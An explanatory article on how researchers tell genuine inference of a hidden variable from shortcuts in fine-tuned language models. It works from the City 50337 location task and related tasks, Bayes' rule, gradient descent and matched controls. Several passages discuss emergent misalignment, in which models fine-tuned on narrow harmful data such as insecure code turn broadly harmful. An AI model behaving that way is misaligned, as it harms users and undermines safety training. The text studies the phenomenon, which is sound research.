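# How experiments tell inference of a hidden variable from shortcut learning in fine-tuned language models

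## Latent variables, fine-tuning and shortcuts

Large language models can learn facts that no document in their training data states. To study this, researchers fine-tune a trained model on examples that all depend on one hidden fact, then ask it questions whose answers follow from that fact. Right answers suggest that the model inferred the fact, but they can also come from memory, word association or a habit that happens to produce the right answer. Much of the experimental work in this area involves distinguishing these explanations.

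One such hidden fact is the identity of a place code-named City 50337. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) trained chat models on about five thousand short exchanges about where this place lies. One exchange puts it 11,800 kilometers from Santiago and another 16,900 kilometers from Sydney. Others give compass directions, such as north of Kinshasa. None gives its real name, its country or anything about life there. After training, the researchers asked the models which of five dishes people commonly eat in City 50337: Beef Wellington, gromperekichelcher, kaassoufflé, boeuf bourguignon or butterkuchen. The distances fit Paris, so the right answer is boeuf bourguignon. On questions of this kind, the smaller of the two models tested put a little over half of its probability on the right dish.

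### Training, loss and hidden variables

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) uses "pretraining" for the first and longest stage of training, in which the model acquires knowledge of language and the world by predicting tokens in vast amounts of text. That knowledge, about French cooking for example, is stored in the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of documents chosen for some purpose, and changes the weights again.

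A single number, the training loss, steers the changes. For one token, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and training adjusts the weights so as to lower the average. Suppose the documents record flips of a coin that lands heads 80 percent of the time, and the model predicts heads with probability q. Its average loss is then

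L(q) = −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q),

which is lowest at q = 0.8, where it comes to about 0.50. A model that treats the coin as fair has a loss of 0.69. So the loss pushes predictions toward the true bias. (Real fine-tuning is less tidy. On exactly this kind of coin, the models that Treutlein and colleagues trained ended up predicting heads more than 90 percent of the time, and the researchers could only guess at the reason.)

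The formula measures only the model's predictions, so loss falls whenever they improve, whether or not the model has inferred anything about the coin. The same is true when the model is trained on distances to City 50337.

The coin's bias and the city's identity are latent variables. A latent variable, written z, is a fact or quantity that shaped the training examples but is not stated in any of them. In latent inference, the model comes to represent one value of z during training and uses it to answer many different questions. A shortcut is any learned rule that fits the training examples, and perhaps some tests, without representing z.

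*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) uses "shortcut" for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026), the experimenters planted a signal that agreed with the correct answer throughout training. In one version the signal was an intermediate value in a written-out chain of reasoning, which the model could copy; in another it was whether the answer fell at an even or an odd position in the text. At test time they kept the format of the task but broke the link between signal and answer. The model trained on these chains of reasoning then usually gave the signal as its answer. Its results on the training examples could not have exposed the problem, because the signal and the correct answer always agreed there.

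### The formal set-up

Treutlein and colleagues describe all their experiments with one scheme. It has a latent state z, drawn from a set Z of possible states, and two functions that generate text from z. The function φ_T produces the training documents, D ~ φ_T(z), and φ_E produces the test questions, Q ~ φ_E(z). They fine-tune the model on D and then test it on Q.

For City 50337, z is the location of Paris. To make a distance example, φ_T picks a known city, computes its distance from Paris and adds a random error of up to 200 kilometers either way. It then converts the result to miles half of the time, rounds it to the nearest hundred and puts it into one of several phrasings. A single example that gives a distance of 11,800 kilometers from Santiago fits every place on a ring about 500 kilometers wide that crosses several continents and oceans. Only the overlap of many such rings identifies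 one city. The researchers left out every known city within 2,000 kilometers of Paris so that no single close neighbor could reveal the location. φ_E produces questions about the city's country, name and food.

In this scheme, the test questions must differ in form from the training documents and draw on knowledge or skills from pretraining, as the food question does. The prompt, which is the text the model receives when it answers, must not contain any document from D.

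This last condition separates the scheme from in-context learning, in which the examples are in the prompt and the weights don't change. Treutlein and colleagues use the name inductive out-of-context reasoning for the other case, in which the model infers z from many separate training documents and uses it later with none of them in the prompt. Either kind of learning can work better than the other, so success or failure with one is a poor guide to the other. When Treutlein and colleagues put up to 200 of their training documents into the prompt of GPT-3.5, it did worse than after fine-tuning. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave a later model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, invented facts to reverse or chain together, and it usually did better with the facts in the prompt than after fine-tuning. Their comparison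 put whole training sets, or large parts of them, in the prompt, and their tasks required deductions from stated facts, whereas the City 50337 task requires an estimate from noisy numbers.

Every training and test prompt in the city experiment opens with the same instruction, which states that a GPS company encodes the world's cities by ID and that the assistant has access to the list. With this help, the model does not need to discover that City 50337 stands for a real city, only which one.

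### Five tasks

The city experiment, called Locations, is one of five. The table gives an example training document and test question for each, with the expected reply after the colon.

| Task | Hidden z | Training example | Test question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | City 50337 is Paris | Distance from Sydney to City 50337: 16,900 km | Country of City 50337: France |
| Coins | Coin KLS lands heads with probability 0.7 | Code that flips KLS and prints the result: H | Stake 25 or 75 on KLS landing heads: 75 |
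| Functions | f divides by 3 and rounds down | `print(f(19))`: 6 | Python definition of f: `lambda x: x // 3` |
| Mixture of Functions | The pair x − 1 and 3x | Inputs 76, 45, −19: outputs 75, 44, −20 | Which of five listed functions were possible: x − 1 and 3x |
| Parity Learning | X1 = 1, X2 = 0, X3 = 0 | `print((X2 + X3 + X1) % 2)`: 1 | Value of X2: 0 |

Coins is the only one of the five tasks in which a named object behaves randomly. Each training set covers four coins with neutral names: two are fair, one is biased toward heads, and one is equally biased toward tails. The bias was 0.7 for half of the models and 0.8 for the other half. A single flip gives almost no information about which value is right, so a model that can tell them apart must have combined information from many documents.

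In the Functions task, the model is trained to predict the outputs of 19 simple arithmetic functions, each with a random six-letter name, for whole numbers between −99 and 98. The tests then ask for a function's definition or, reversing the training task, for an input that would produce a given output. Sums and compositions of functions are the one exception to the rule that test formats stay out of the training data. The researchers trained the model on these operations with eight of the functions, because the task proved too hard without this practice. They then tested the operations on nine of the other eleven, leaving out the two whose output is True or False.

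A model can associate what it learns with a name like "City 50337". Mixture of Functions provides no such name. Each run uses two functions from a set of five, and each training document shows three inputs with their outputs from one of the two, without naming the function. The hidden variable is the pair of functions, and a reply counts as correct only if it lists both and no others.

Parity Learning has eight variables, each 0 or 1. A training document adds up four, five or six of them and reports whether the sum is odd (1) or even (0). Most of these sums don't determine any single variable, so the model has to find values that satisfy many equations at once. However, the researchers drew the variables with replacement, so a variable can occur twice in a sum and cancel out. A count of the combinations shows that about 18 percent of the five-variable sums reduce to the value of one variable.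 Those documents nearly state that variable's value, though not under its own name.

The researchers did several complete fine-tuning runs for each task, each with its own random seed, invented names and data order. Repetition matters because no invented name is perfectly neutral. For example, when the model was asked what a function computes, some function names that happened to begin with "py" led it to reply with the sort of message Python prints about a function object.

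The experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, plus Llama 3 for Parity Learning. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and OpenAI's *Deprecation notice* set October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for two of the versions involved. Their scores therefore give little evidence of what a current model could infer. The experimental designs are still in use. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) reused Locations and Functions with Gemma 3 12B, a model with public weights, to examine what fine-tuning changes inside it.

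### What a right answer leaves open

The formal scheme requires test questions that a model can answer well only by learning z, and we need evidence that a particular set of questions meets this condition. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026), a primer by Owain Evans, one of the researchers behind the five tasks, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that takes non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning does not appear in the model's context. Evans writes that "often we do not know for sure" whether a model reasoned or just memorized its reply. He suggests looking for examples that a model is very unlikely to have memorized, such as who won the Nobel Prize in literature in the year Taylor Swift was born (Camilo José Cela). This is sensible, but it relies on judging what is plausible and addresses only memorized replies.

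The model that picks boeuf bourguignon may simply favor Paris. Pretrained models are biased toward famous cities. When Treutlein and colleagues made Ankara the hidden city, GPT-3.5 settled on Istanbul, even though its training data included distances to nearby Turkish towns. They therefore used five large, well-known cities, which made learning possible but also made lucky guesses more likely. To correct for these guesses, they measured how often the model names Paris when asked about one of the other codes, and on multiple-choice questions they compared it with a model that had not been fine-tuned. These baselines can detect a fixed preference for Paris, but not a rule that the model learned from the training documents.

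Word association could supply such a rule. Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned a model on made-up syllogisms and found that it answered new questions about them better than chance. They point out that sentences of the form "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may make "All X include Z" more likely by association alone. Locations may allow a similar shortcut. Because the researchers dropped all cities within 2,000 kilometers of the hidden city, Brussels and Madrid never occur in an example about City 50337, though they can occur in examples about the code for Tokyo. A model could therefore use the names that appear with a code as a clue to its location, without using the distances. There is no evidence that GPT-3.5 did this, but a correct answer about the city's food doesn't rule it out.

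Behavior learned on one kind of prompt can also spread to similar prompts. The most familiar example is emergent misalignment, broadly harmful behavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples such as insecure code. One interpretation is that the model infers what sort of character would write such data. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects that interpretation and argues that one can predict the spread from how the model represents the data before fine-tuning.

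Even the size of an effect may have a mundane cause. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a small number of well-behaved examples seemed to realign misaligned models almost immediately. Most of this effect came from the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers equalized the lengths while preserving the content, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

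A last possibility is that a model stores thousands of distances as separate items and combines them only when someone asks about food. It would then reason its way to the right answer, but it would not have inferred the latent variable during training. Evans allows that the reasoning may happen over the course of training or in the forward pass, the single computation that turns a prompt into probabilities for the next token.

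A single right answer can fit all of these accounts, so researchers vary the training data, the questions or the point of measurement and look for results that fit some accounts but not others. For example, one can calculate in advance how a learner that followed Bayes' rule would respond to new evidence. A matched control is a second training set that keeps the words, prompts and counts of the original but removes or changes z. Any effect that still appears after training on the control must have a source other than z. Researchers also use held-out formats, which are kinds of questions about z that never occurred in the fine-tuning data, to test how far the learning extends beyond the trained task. To test verbalization, they ask the model to state z directly, in free text or by choosing among options. A dose-response curve plots the size of an effect against the number of training examples,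 and its shape may differ between gradual accumulation of evidence and rote learning.

Other experiments train a model on conflicting evidence to find out which statements it internalizes, meaning which ones it treats as true when it answers other questions. Changing the order of the training data tests for exchangeability, the property that the order of the examples carries no information and so should not affect the conclusion. Measures of similarity and association between training and test prompts estimate how much generalization to expect if the model never represents z. Measurements inside the model can indicate whether it represents z, and whether it already does so during training or only when it receives the question.

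## What belief updating and its rivals predict

According to one hypothesis, fine-tuning acts like Bayesian inference over z. The pretrained model starts with a probability for each possible value of z. Each training example shifts probability toward the values that make that example likely, and the model uses the updated probabilities to answer later questions. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, apply this idea to the persona a chatbot plays. In their account, pretraining gives the model a range of possible personas, and each training episode strengthens those that would have given the trained reply and weakens the rest. A malicious programmer is more likely than a conscientious one to write insecure code, so training on insecure code strengthens malicious personas. They state formally that training after pretraining "can be viewed as" this kind of update,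 which leaves open whether anything in the weights carries it out.

### Bayes' rule in log-odds

Take two hypotheses about z, A and B, and a set of training examples D = d₁, …, dₙ that are independent once z is fixed. Bayes' rule then reads

ln [P(A | D) / P(B | D)] = ln [P(A) / P(B)] + Σᵢ ln [P(dᵢ | A) / P(dᵢ | B)].

The left side is the posterior log-odds, the logarithm of how many times more probable A is than B after the evidence. The first term on the right is the prior log-odds, the same quantity before the evidence. Each term in the sum is the log-likelihood ratio for one example, which is positive if the example is more likely under A and negative if it is more likely under B.

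Suppose a model reads documents about a place called Town 318, which lies either on the coast or inland. Before training it considers inland four times as probable. It then sees three documents, with these invented probabilities:

| Document | Probability if coastal | Probability if inland | Likelihood ratio | Log-odds of coastal afterward | Probability of coastal afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
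| None yet | | | | −1.39 | 0.20 |
| Restaurant bill with fresh crab | 0.06 | 0.02 | 3 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Complaint about gulls | 0.08 | 0.02 | 4 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Report of a late frost | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1/2 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

No document mentions the sea, and none settles the matter alone. Together they triple the probability that the town is coastal.

Four predictions follow from the formula. Each new independent document of a given strength moves the log-odds by the same amount, however many came before. A reworded copy of the crab bill should leave the log-odds roughly unchanged, because once the learner has seen the original, the copy is about equally likely under both hypotheses.

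The order of the documents does not matter if they are exchangeable. With the frost report first and the crab bill last, the log-odds pass through −2.08 and −0.69 but still end at 0.41. (If the documents were dated and the harbor had silted up along the way, their order would carry information, and the prediction would not apply.)

The same posterior also serves every question about z. The probability of an answer is

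P(answer | question, D) = Σ_z P(answer | question, z) P(z | D),

and only the first factor changes from question to question. If 90 percent of coastal towns and 10 percent of inland towns have a harbor, the learner should give Town 318 a 58 percent chance of having one. Answers on different subjects should therefore rise and fall together as training changes the posterior. Similar scores are not enough to show this. In *Connecting the Dots*, GPT-3.5 named the right city in 56 percent of its free-form replies and put 57 percent of its probability on the right dish. But a model that was sure of the city 56 percent of the time, always knew the dish in those cases and otherwise guessed among five would score about 65 percent on food. The lower figure may only reflect gaps in what the model knows about food.

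Finally, a stronger prior takes more evidence to overturn. The three documents about Town 318 contribute 0.60 each on average. Starting from odds of 1 to 4, the learner needs between two and three such documents to reach even odds, and starting from 1 to 400 it needs about ten. GPT-3.5's choice of Istanbul when the hidden city was Ankara is consistent with a strong prior for famous cities. But with enough distances, an exact Bayesian learner would have switched to Ankara.

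These calculations use the learner's prior and likelihoods, which researchers can't read directly from a language model. If they choose these freely, they can make Bayes' rule fit almost any single result. Experiments can test the hypothesis by comparing conditions that should share a prior, such as two orderings of the same documents.

### Five rivals

Each of the following accounts can produce right answers without latent inference during training.

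*Memorized answers.* The model stores replies to particular questions, and its success doesn't extend to questions whose answers it never saw.

*A habit tied to the prompt template.* The model learns to reply in a certain way whenever a prompt has a certain form, whichever name the prompt contains. To correct for guessing, *Connecting the Dots* used a baseline that asked about one name and scored the reply against the answer for another. This baseline can also expose a template habit. In the Functions task, a model that always gave one of the 19 trained definitions, regardless of the name, would average 1/19 on both the real test and the baseline.

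One rival to belief updating is association between words that occur together. If "Town 318" often appears near "crab", and "crab" often appears near "harbor" in pretraining, the model may link the town to harbors without representing where the town is.

*Spread to similar prompts.* Fine-tuning changes how a model processes the training prompts and other prompts that it represents in a similar way. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found signs of this in models fine-tuned on narrow harmful data. The models' internal activations shifted in similar directions for training and test prompts. At the last token of the prompt, the shifts were more alike when the two sets had overlapped more before fine-tuning.

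Under *recall at question time*, the model stores the training examples separately and works out z only when a question requires it. *Connecting the Dots* argues against this because GPT-3.5 essentially failed on Locations, Coins and Parity Learning when the training documents were in its prompt. A model that could not infer z from documents in its prompt was unlikely to infer it in a single forward pass from documents it had to recall. The argument is weaker for Functions and Mixture of Functions, where the model beat the baselines from the prompt alone. It also assumes, perhaps wrongly, that recalling an example from the weights resembles reading it in a prompt.

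The table lists each account's predictions for each family of tests, assuming that only that account is true of the model. Several may be true of one model at once.

| Test | Belief updating | Memorized answers | Template habit | Word association | Spread | Recall at question time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched control without z | Effect disappears | Remains if the answers remain | Remains | Remains if the word pairings remain | Mostly remains | Disappears |
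| Held-out format | Succeeds if the model can get from z to the answer | Fails | Fails once the template changes | Succeeds where the associated word is right | Weakens as similarity falls | Succeeds if one forward pass can combine the examples |
| Stating z | Likely, not certain | Fails unless training stated z | Same reply for every name | Right if z has the strongest association | Only for prompts close to training | Possible |
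| More examples | New evidence counts, copies do not | Each answer grows with its own copies | Copies count | Copies count | Follows the amount of training | Grows with the examples the model can retrieve |
| Conflicting evidence | Reliable evidence weighs more | Most repeated answer wins | Most frequent reply wins | Most frequent pairing wins | Most similar training prompts win | Depends on which examples the question brings up |
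| Changed order | No effect | Recent answers gain | Recent replies gain | Recent pairings gain | Recent training gains | Recent examples gain |
| Inside the model, before any question | z present | Stored answers | No z | Word links | General shift, no z | Separate examples, no z |

Belief updating and recall at question time make clearly different predictions only in the last row, so asking the model questions can hardly tell them apart. The row on order is also inconclusive, because a model that represents z learned it by gradient descent and so may favor recent examples too.

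### Where gradient descent departs from Bayes' rule

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the basic method for training neural networks, takes a small random batch of examples, finds the direction in weight space that reduces the loss on that batch fastest, and moves the weights a short way in that direction. The learning rate, ε, scales the step. Bayes' rule has no learning rate, because the evidence alone determines the size of the update.

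A toy version of Town 318 shows how much this matters. Suppose the model has one adjustable weight, w, which is its log-odds that the town is coastal, and already knows how likely each document is in either kind of town. Its prediction for a document is then the average of the coastal and inland probabilities, weighted by its current belief. Differentiating the loss gives the step

change in w = ε × (p_after − p_before),

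where p_before is the model's current probability that the town is coastal and p_after is the probability that Bayes' rule would assign once it had seen the document. The crab bill should raise this probability from 0.20 to 0.43. With ε = 1, gradient descent raises w by 0.23, whereas Bayes' rule raises it by 1.10. A learning rate of 4.8 would close the gap for this document, but matching the Bayesian steps that follow would take 4.3 for the gulls and 4.6 for the frost. If the model were already 99.9 percent sure of the coast, matching the effect of the frost report would take a learning rate of nearly 700. Gradient descent therefore abandons a near-certain belief far more slowly than Bayes' rule does.

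Training repeatedly on the same documents causes a larger error. A Bayesian learner that rereads the three documents keeps its probability of a coastal town at 0.60, since it has already counted them. The toy model takes another set of steps on each pass, and with a small learning rate and enough passes, its probability approaches 1, because assigning all the probability to the coast fits these three documents better than any mixture of the two hypotheses.

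Training on a file only once doesn't remove the problem if the file contains repeated examples. The Functions data in *Connecting the Dots* contained around 13 examples for each function and input-output pair, and in Mixture of Functions the model was trained on each pair about 45 times per function. When a function is fixed, the thirteenth example showing that f(19) is 6 adds no information to the first, but training on it still changes the weights.

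Unlike the Bayesian sum, which keeps every term, gradient descent can also overwrite earlier learning, because a neural network stores old and new learning in the same weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that broad harmful behavior after narrow fine-tuning may partly be a loss of earlier safety training, in which case the model would be reverting to pretrained behavior without inferring anything new. Their evidence is modest. On their two larger question sets, the fine-tuned models' harm scores for individual questions correlated with the pretrained model's at about 0.3 on average, and most of the fine-tuned models also differed from it in their typical scores.

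### When training approximates Bayesian sampling

Even if the individual steps are not Bayesian, the place where training ends up may be. A Bayesian sampler picks a complete setting of the weights at random, with the probability that the posterior gives to that setting. Mandt, Hoffman and Blei (2017), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, showed when SGD comes close to this. With a constant learning rate, SGD first heads toward a minimum of the loss and then keeps bouncing around it, because each batch gives a slightly different gradient. Over a long time the bouncing traces out a fixed distribution. It best matches the posterior when the learning rate is

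ε* = 2 (S / N) × D / Tr(BBᵀ),

where S is the batch size, N the number of training examples, D the number of weights, and Tr(BBᵀ) the total variance of the gradient from one example to another.

The derivation assumes that the gradient noise is Gaussian, that the steps are small enough to treat as continuous motion, and that near the minimum the noise covariance is constant and the loss is quadratic. Mandt and colleagues say that these assumptions often fail early in training, before SGD gets near a minimum. This seriously limits how well the theory applies to fine-tuning, because each Locations model passed only once through 25,225 examples and may never have gotten that close.

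The quadratic bowl is doubtful for neural networks in any case, since their weights can often move in some directions without changing the loss. *Almost Bayesian* (Hennick and De Baerdemacker, 2025) allows for these flat directions by modeling late training as diffusion through a porous material. Under its assumptions, SGD settles locally into a modified posterior that gives extra weight to the regions it can easily reach. Researchers sometimes add noise to SGD to make it sample from the posterior. There are proofs that this works across the whole space of weights, but *From Global to Local* (2025) concludes that they rest on assumptions that probably fail for neural networks.

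Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, directly measured how closely the results of training match Bayesian sampling. They trained between ten thousand and a million small networks per experiment on simple classification tasks, all to zero training error, and counted how often each pattern of answers on a test set appeared. They compared these frequencies with estimates of how often each pattern would appear if they drew weights at random and kept only the networks that fit the training data. The two sets of probabilities agreed well, and in both, simple patterns with few errors were much more likely. Batch size and optimizer choice had smaller effects.

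These networks started from random weights, whereas fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model. The posterior in this work is also a distribution over weights, while the hypothesis about fine-tuning concerns a distribution over z inside one trained model. A perfect sampler could return some networks that put all their probability on Paris and others that put it all on Brussels, with the right frequencies across many runs, even though no single network encoded a graded belief.

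### Why a broad solution can win

Sampling theory helps explain which solution a model learns when two fit the training examples equally well. Often one is narrow and confined to the trained task, while the other is broad and also changes behavior elsewhere. The log-likelihood ratios then sum to zero, so the prior determines which solution is more probable. In a Bayesian treatment of neural networks, the prior depends on how much of the space of weights each solution occupies. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) similarly argues that a posterior sampler lands in a given minimum with probability proportional to the total posterior probability around it, so it can be more likely to land in a wide basin than in a narrow one of equal depth.

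*Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (Soligo et al., 2026) compares two such solutions in models trained on narrow harmful data. A model can learn to give harmful answers only in the trained domain, but the researchers had to penalize changes in its behavior elsewhere to get this result. The broad solution was more efficient, reaching a lower loss for a weight change of the same size. It was also more stable, because disturbing the weights worsened its fit less. A prior favoring small weight changes and wide basins would therefore favor the broad solution.

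Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using several schedules that raised and lowered the learning rate, and searched for a run that fit the training data better than another run and also behaved better on unrelated questions. The largest such improvement in behavior was small and shrank as they used more test questions, as expected from sampling noise. They tested only one model and one dataset, so narrow solutions may be easier to reach with others.

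A preference for broad solutions is not by itself evidence of inference about a persona. If pretraining has left the model with a direction in its weights that makes harmful replies of every kind more likely, gradient descent may move the weights in that direction simply because doing so lowers the loss quickly. Harmful behavior would then spread to similar prompts without the model forming any hypothesis about who wrote the data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the reason for the broad generalization as an open question.

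### A lookup table that passes every test

If a model answered every question anyone asked about City 50337 by looking up a separate reply in an enormous table, would it have inferred the city? The table would contain replies about French food and French politics, the right distance to Sydney, and even the answers a Bayesian learner would give after conflicting evidence.

Psychologists face the same problem with people. In *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception*, Maloney and Mamassian (2009) argue that near-ideal performance is weak evidence of Bayesian processing, because a very different process can achieve it. They propose testing transfer by giving people a new combination of familiar elements and seeing whether they adapt without further practice.

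*Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task* (Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues, 2020) reports such a test. Volunteers used eight scattered dots and what they had learned about an octopus's usual hiding places to guess where it was. After three blocks of practice, the experimenters introduced more widely scattered dots. A Bayesian observer would immediately rely less on these dots, while someone with a learned table would need feedback first. In the first experiment, the volunteers did not rely on them significantly less. In the second, after hearing that one kind of octopus varied more in position than the other, the volunteers did adjust, but by much less than an ideal observer would.

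In a similar test for City 50337, researchers would teach the fine-tuned model an invented fact about Paris, such as a new festival, using documents that never mention the code. A model that uses one representation of Paris for both names should then place the festival in City 50337. An ordinary table would need a new entry to give that answer. The imaginary table already has the entry because it is assumed to pass every test, so no list of questions can show that it is a table.

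The table's entries still need an explanation. The fine-tuning data contained distances and compass directions but nothing about food. If training on these data changed thousands of separate replies so that all of them fit Paris, the inference from the distances must have happened during training instead of in the finished model. A few entries could be correct by accident, but this becomes less plausible with every new kind of question.

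The finished model still would not count as a case of latent inference, because it does not represent a single value of z. Changing a model's representation of z should change all the replies that depend on it, whereas a table has a separate entry for each reply, so changing one entry doesn't affect the others. Testing for this difference requires intervening inside the model.

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) reports such an intervention on models that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they must infer. The study compared two versions of Gemma 2 9B, one trained to imitate the recommendations of an ideal Bayesian assistant and the other trained on the user's true choices. The first agreed with the ideal assistant in 84 percent of cases and the second in 69 percent, but shuffling the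 evidence did not significantly change the accuracy of either. A simple classifier could read estimates of the user's preferences from the internal activations of both, though more accurately in the first. The researchers then replaced the internal estimate with a different one. The model trained on Bayesian recommendations made the recommendation that the new estimate implied, or rightly kept its old one, with a balanced accuracy of 77 percent. The other model scored 52 percent, close to chance, so it apparently made little use of the information it carried about the user's preferences. The updating in this study happened within the prompt, so the results don't transfer to fine-tuning, though the method could.

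Latent inference is a loosely specified mechanism in which a single represented value drives many answers, however the model arrived at that value. "Bayesian" describes a pattern of response to evidence, which many mechanisms could produce. Either can occur without the other. The imaginary table follows Bayes' rule in all its replies but represents no city. If a model settled on Istanbul despite thousands of distances pointing to Ankara, and then gave Istanbul's food, history and climate whenever someone asked, it would depart from Bayes' rule but clearly show latent inference.

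## Controls that keep the words and remove the hidden structure

Fine-tuning on distances to City 50337 gives a model evidence about the hidden variable z, but it also exposes the model to particular prompts, words and replies at particular frequencies. A matched control keeps that exposure the same but removes the evidence about z.

A good control removes the dependence of the replies on the hidden variable z and keeps four other features of the original training the same. It uses the same prompts, because behavior can spread from trained prompts to similar ones, and the same vocabulary, because words that occur together can become associated. Each reply appears as often as it did in the original data, because a model can score well by favoring common replies. The number of weight updates is also the same, because longer training changes a model more, whatever the data contain. It is hard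 in practice to do all of this at once.

### Scrambling one city's distances

The training data for City 50337, one of five unknown places in *Connecting the Dots*, show what a control involves. *Connecting the Dots* compares each unknown place with 500 known cities, by distance and by compass direction, in five phrasings each, which makes 5,000 examples for each one. Another 45 examples compare the place with itself and with the other four unknown places.

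To build the control, one would shuffle the 500 true distances among the 500 known cities, then add noise, convert units and round as before. The prompts would stay the same and each number would occur about as often as in the original data, but Melbourne might be assigned Cairo's distance.

No point on the globe fits the shuffled distances. Sydney and Melbourne are about 700 kilometers apart, so a place's distances to the two cities can differ by at most about 700 kilometers. Paris is about 16,900 kilometers from Sydney and 16,800 from Melbourne. If the shuffle gives Melbourne the 3,200 kilometers between Paris and Cairo and leaves Sydney's distance unchanged, the two distances differ by 13,700 kilometers, far more than the noise can explain. Shuffling the distances to 500 cities would create many such contradictions.

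A control can easily leave z in the data by accident. The compass directions need shuffling too, since together they confine the city to a small region, and so do the comparisons with the other unknown places. If the codes for Tokyo, New York, São Paulo and Lagos keep their true data, the model can locate those four cities and then find Paris from its true distances to them. Each shuffled distance should also be the same in all five phrasings. Otherwise the control would contain conflicting distances for the same pair of cities, while the original distances for a pair differ only by the noise.

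The shuffle is meant to preserve one clue, which is that cities near Paris, such as Brussels and Madrid, are missing from the examples about City 50337. If a model trained on the shuffled data still favored France, the missing names would be a likely reason. The Locations baselines in *Connecting the Dots* do not include this control.

A control that preserves the frequency of every reply still leaves a weaker clue in the distances themselves. Most countries are within 10,000 kilometers of Paris, but few are that close to Wellington, so a list of 500 distances with no names attached still contains some information about where the place is. Giving all five codes the same set of numbers would remove this clue but change the frequencies.

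### Why the training loss matters

A model that has located City 50337 can work out distances it was not trained on. GPT-3.5 was off by 283 kilometers on average for cities left out of its training data. Shuffling the distances removes any rule that connects them, so a model can only memorize them.

The loss measures this difference. For a reply in kilometers, the added noise leaves four or five possible multiples of 100, so even a model that has inferred the exact location can't get its average loss for the whole number much below 1.5. A model that has learned only how often each number occurs has to spread its probability over as many as 180 values, for a loss of up to ln 180, or about 5.2. A model trained on scrambled data can get a lower loss than that by memorizing, but each distance appears only five times during training.

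The two models therefore receive the same number of updates, but the updates differ in kind. Large errors that follow no pattern could disrupt what the control learned before fine-tuning, and it might then fail the food question because it had lost its knowledge of food. Researchers should report the training loss for both models and ask each one what people eat in Paris, using the city's name. Training the control for longer would lower its loss, but the number of updates would no longer match. Since no single control can match both, it makes sense to run one matched on updates and another matched on loss.

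### A different valid value of z

Another solution is to give the control a hidden structure of its own. Suppose the distances for City 50337 are computed from Tokyo. The model can then learn these data as easily as the originals, and the right answer to the food question changes from a French dish to a Japanese one. (Distances that consistently point to a wrong city are coherent errors, whereas scrambled ones are random. The difference matters when a model is trained on conflicting evidence.)

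The Coins task contains a particularly clean version of this control. The bias was 0.7 for half of the models and 0.8 for the others. Both groups had the same prompts and the same two possible replies, and heads made up about half of all flips in each group because the coins biased toward heads balanced those biased toward tails. The groups differed only in the proportions of heads and tails for individual coins.

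When asked whether a biased coin's probability was 0.7 or 0.8, all the models preferred 0.8. A researcher who tested only the models trained on 0.8 would have concluded that they had learned the bias. But those models preferred 0.8 more strongly than the others did, and the researchers could use the strength of the preference to correctly classify 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all 8 GPT-4 models. Distinguishing the two probabilities with 90 percent accuracy requires at least 122 flips.

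This comparison shows that the answers depend on z, but it can't rule out a shortcut that changes along with z. A model trained on the 0.8 coin also became more confident in predicting heads for that coin, and that confidence alone might make it more likely to answer with a larger number. In Locations, moving the hidden city to Tokyo would also change which names are missing from the data.

### Comparisons without a second training set

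The easiest comparison is with the chat model before fine-tuning, which reveals preferences that were there from the start. For example, when the researchers offered the hidden city's country along with its closest neighbors, this model did well because it tended to choose the country in the middle of the group. They therefore built the options around a different country. To ask about France, they used the countries closest to Belgium, so France was no longer in the middle.

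The model before fine-tuning is a poor baseline for open questions. It usually responds with a refusal when asked what City 50337 is, so any fine-tuned model that answers looks good by comparison. For these questions, the researchers used the harder baseline, which scores the same answer when the question uses other names.

In the Functions task, let aᵢ be the correct definition of the function named fᵢ. The score S and the baseline B are

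S = (1/19) Σᵢ P(aᵢ | fᵢ),  B = (1/19²) Σᵢ Σⱼ P(aᵢ | fⱼ),

where P(aᵢ | fⱼ) is the probability that the model gives definition aᵢ when asked about fⱼ. Suppose that it always replies with one of the 19 definitions. Then for each name the probabilities of the 19 definitions add up to 1, the double sum is 19, and B is 19/361, or 1/19. That is about 5 percent, whether or not the model knows which definition belongs to which name. If half of its replies are irrelevant, B falls to about 2.6 percent, which makes the baseline easier to beat.

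A score S well above the baseline B shows that the model connects definitions to the right names, which a general bias toward x + 14 could not produce. It does not show how the model made the connection, because S and B come from the same fine-tuned model. Any shortcut tied to a name, such as the list of cities missing from a code's examples, raises S just as real inference would. Only a different training set can separate those two explanations. The baseline also requires names, which Mixture of Functions doesn't have. For that task, the researchers measured how often the models chose any two of the five possible functions.

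### Emergent misalignment and its controls

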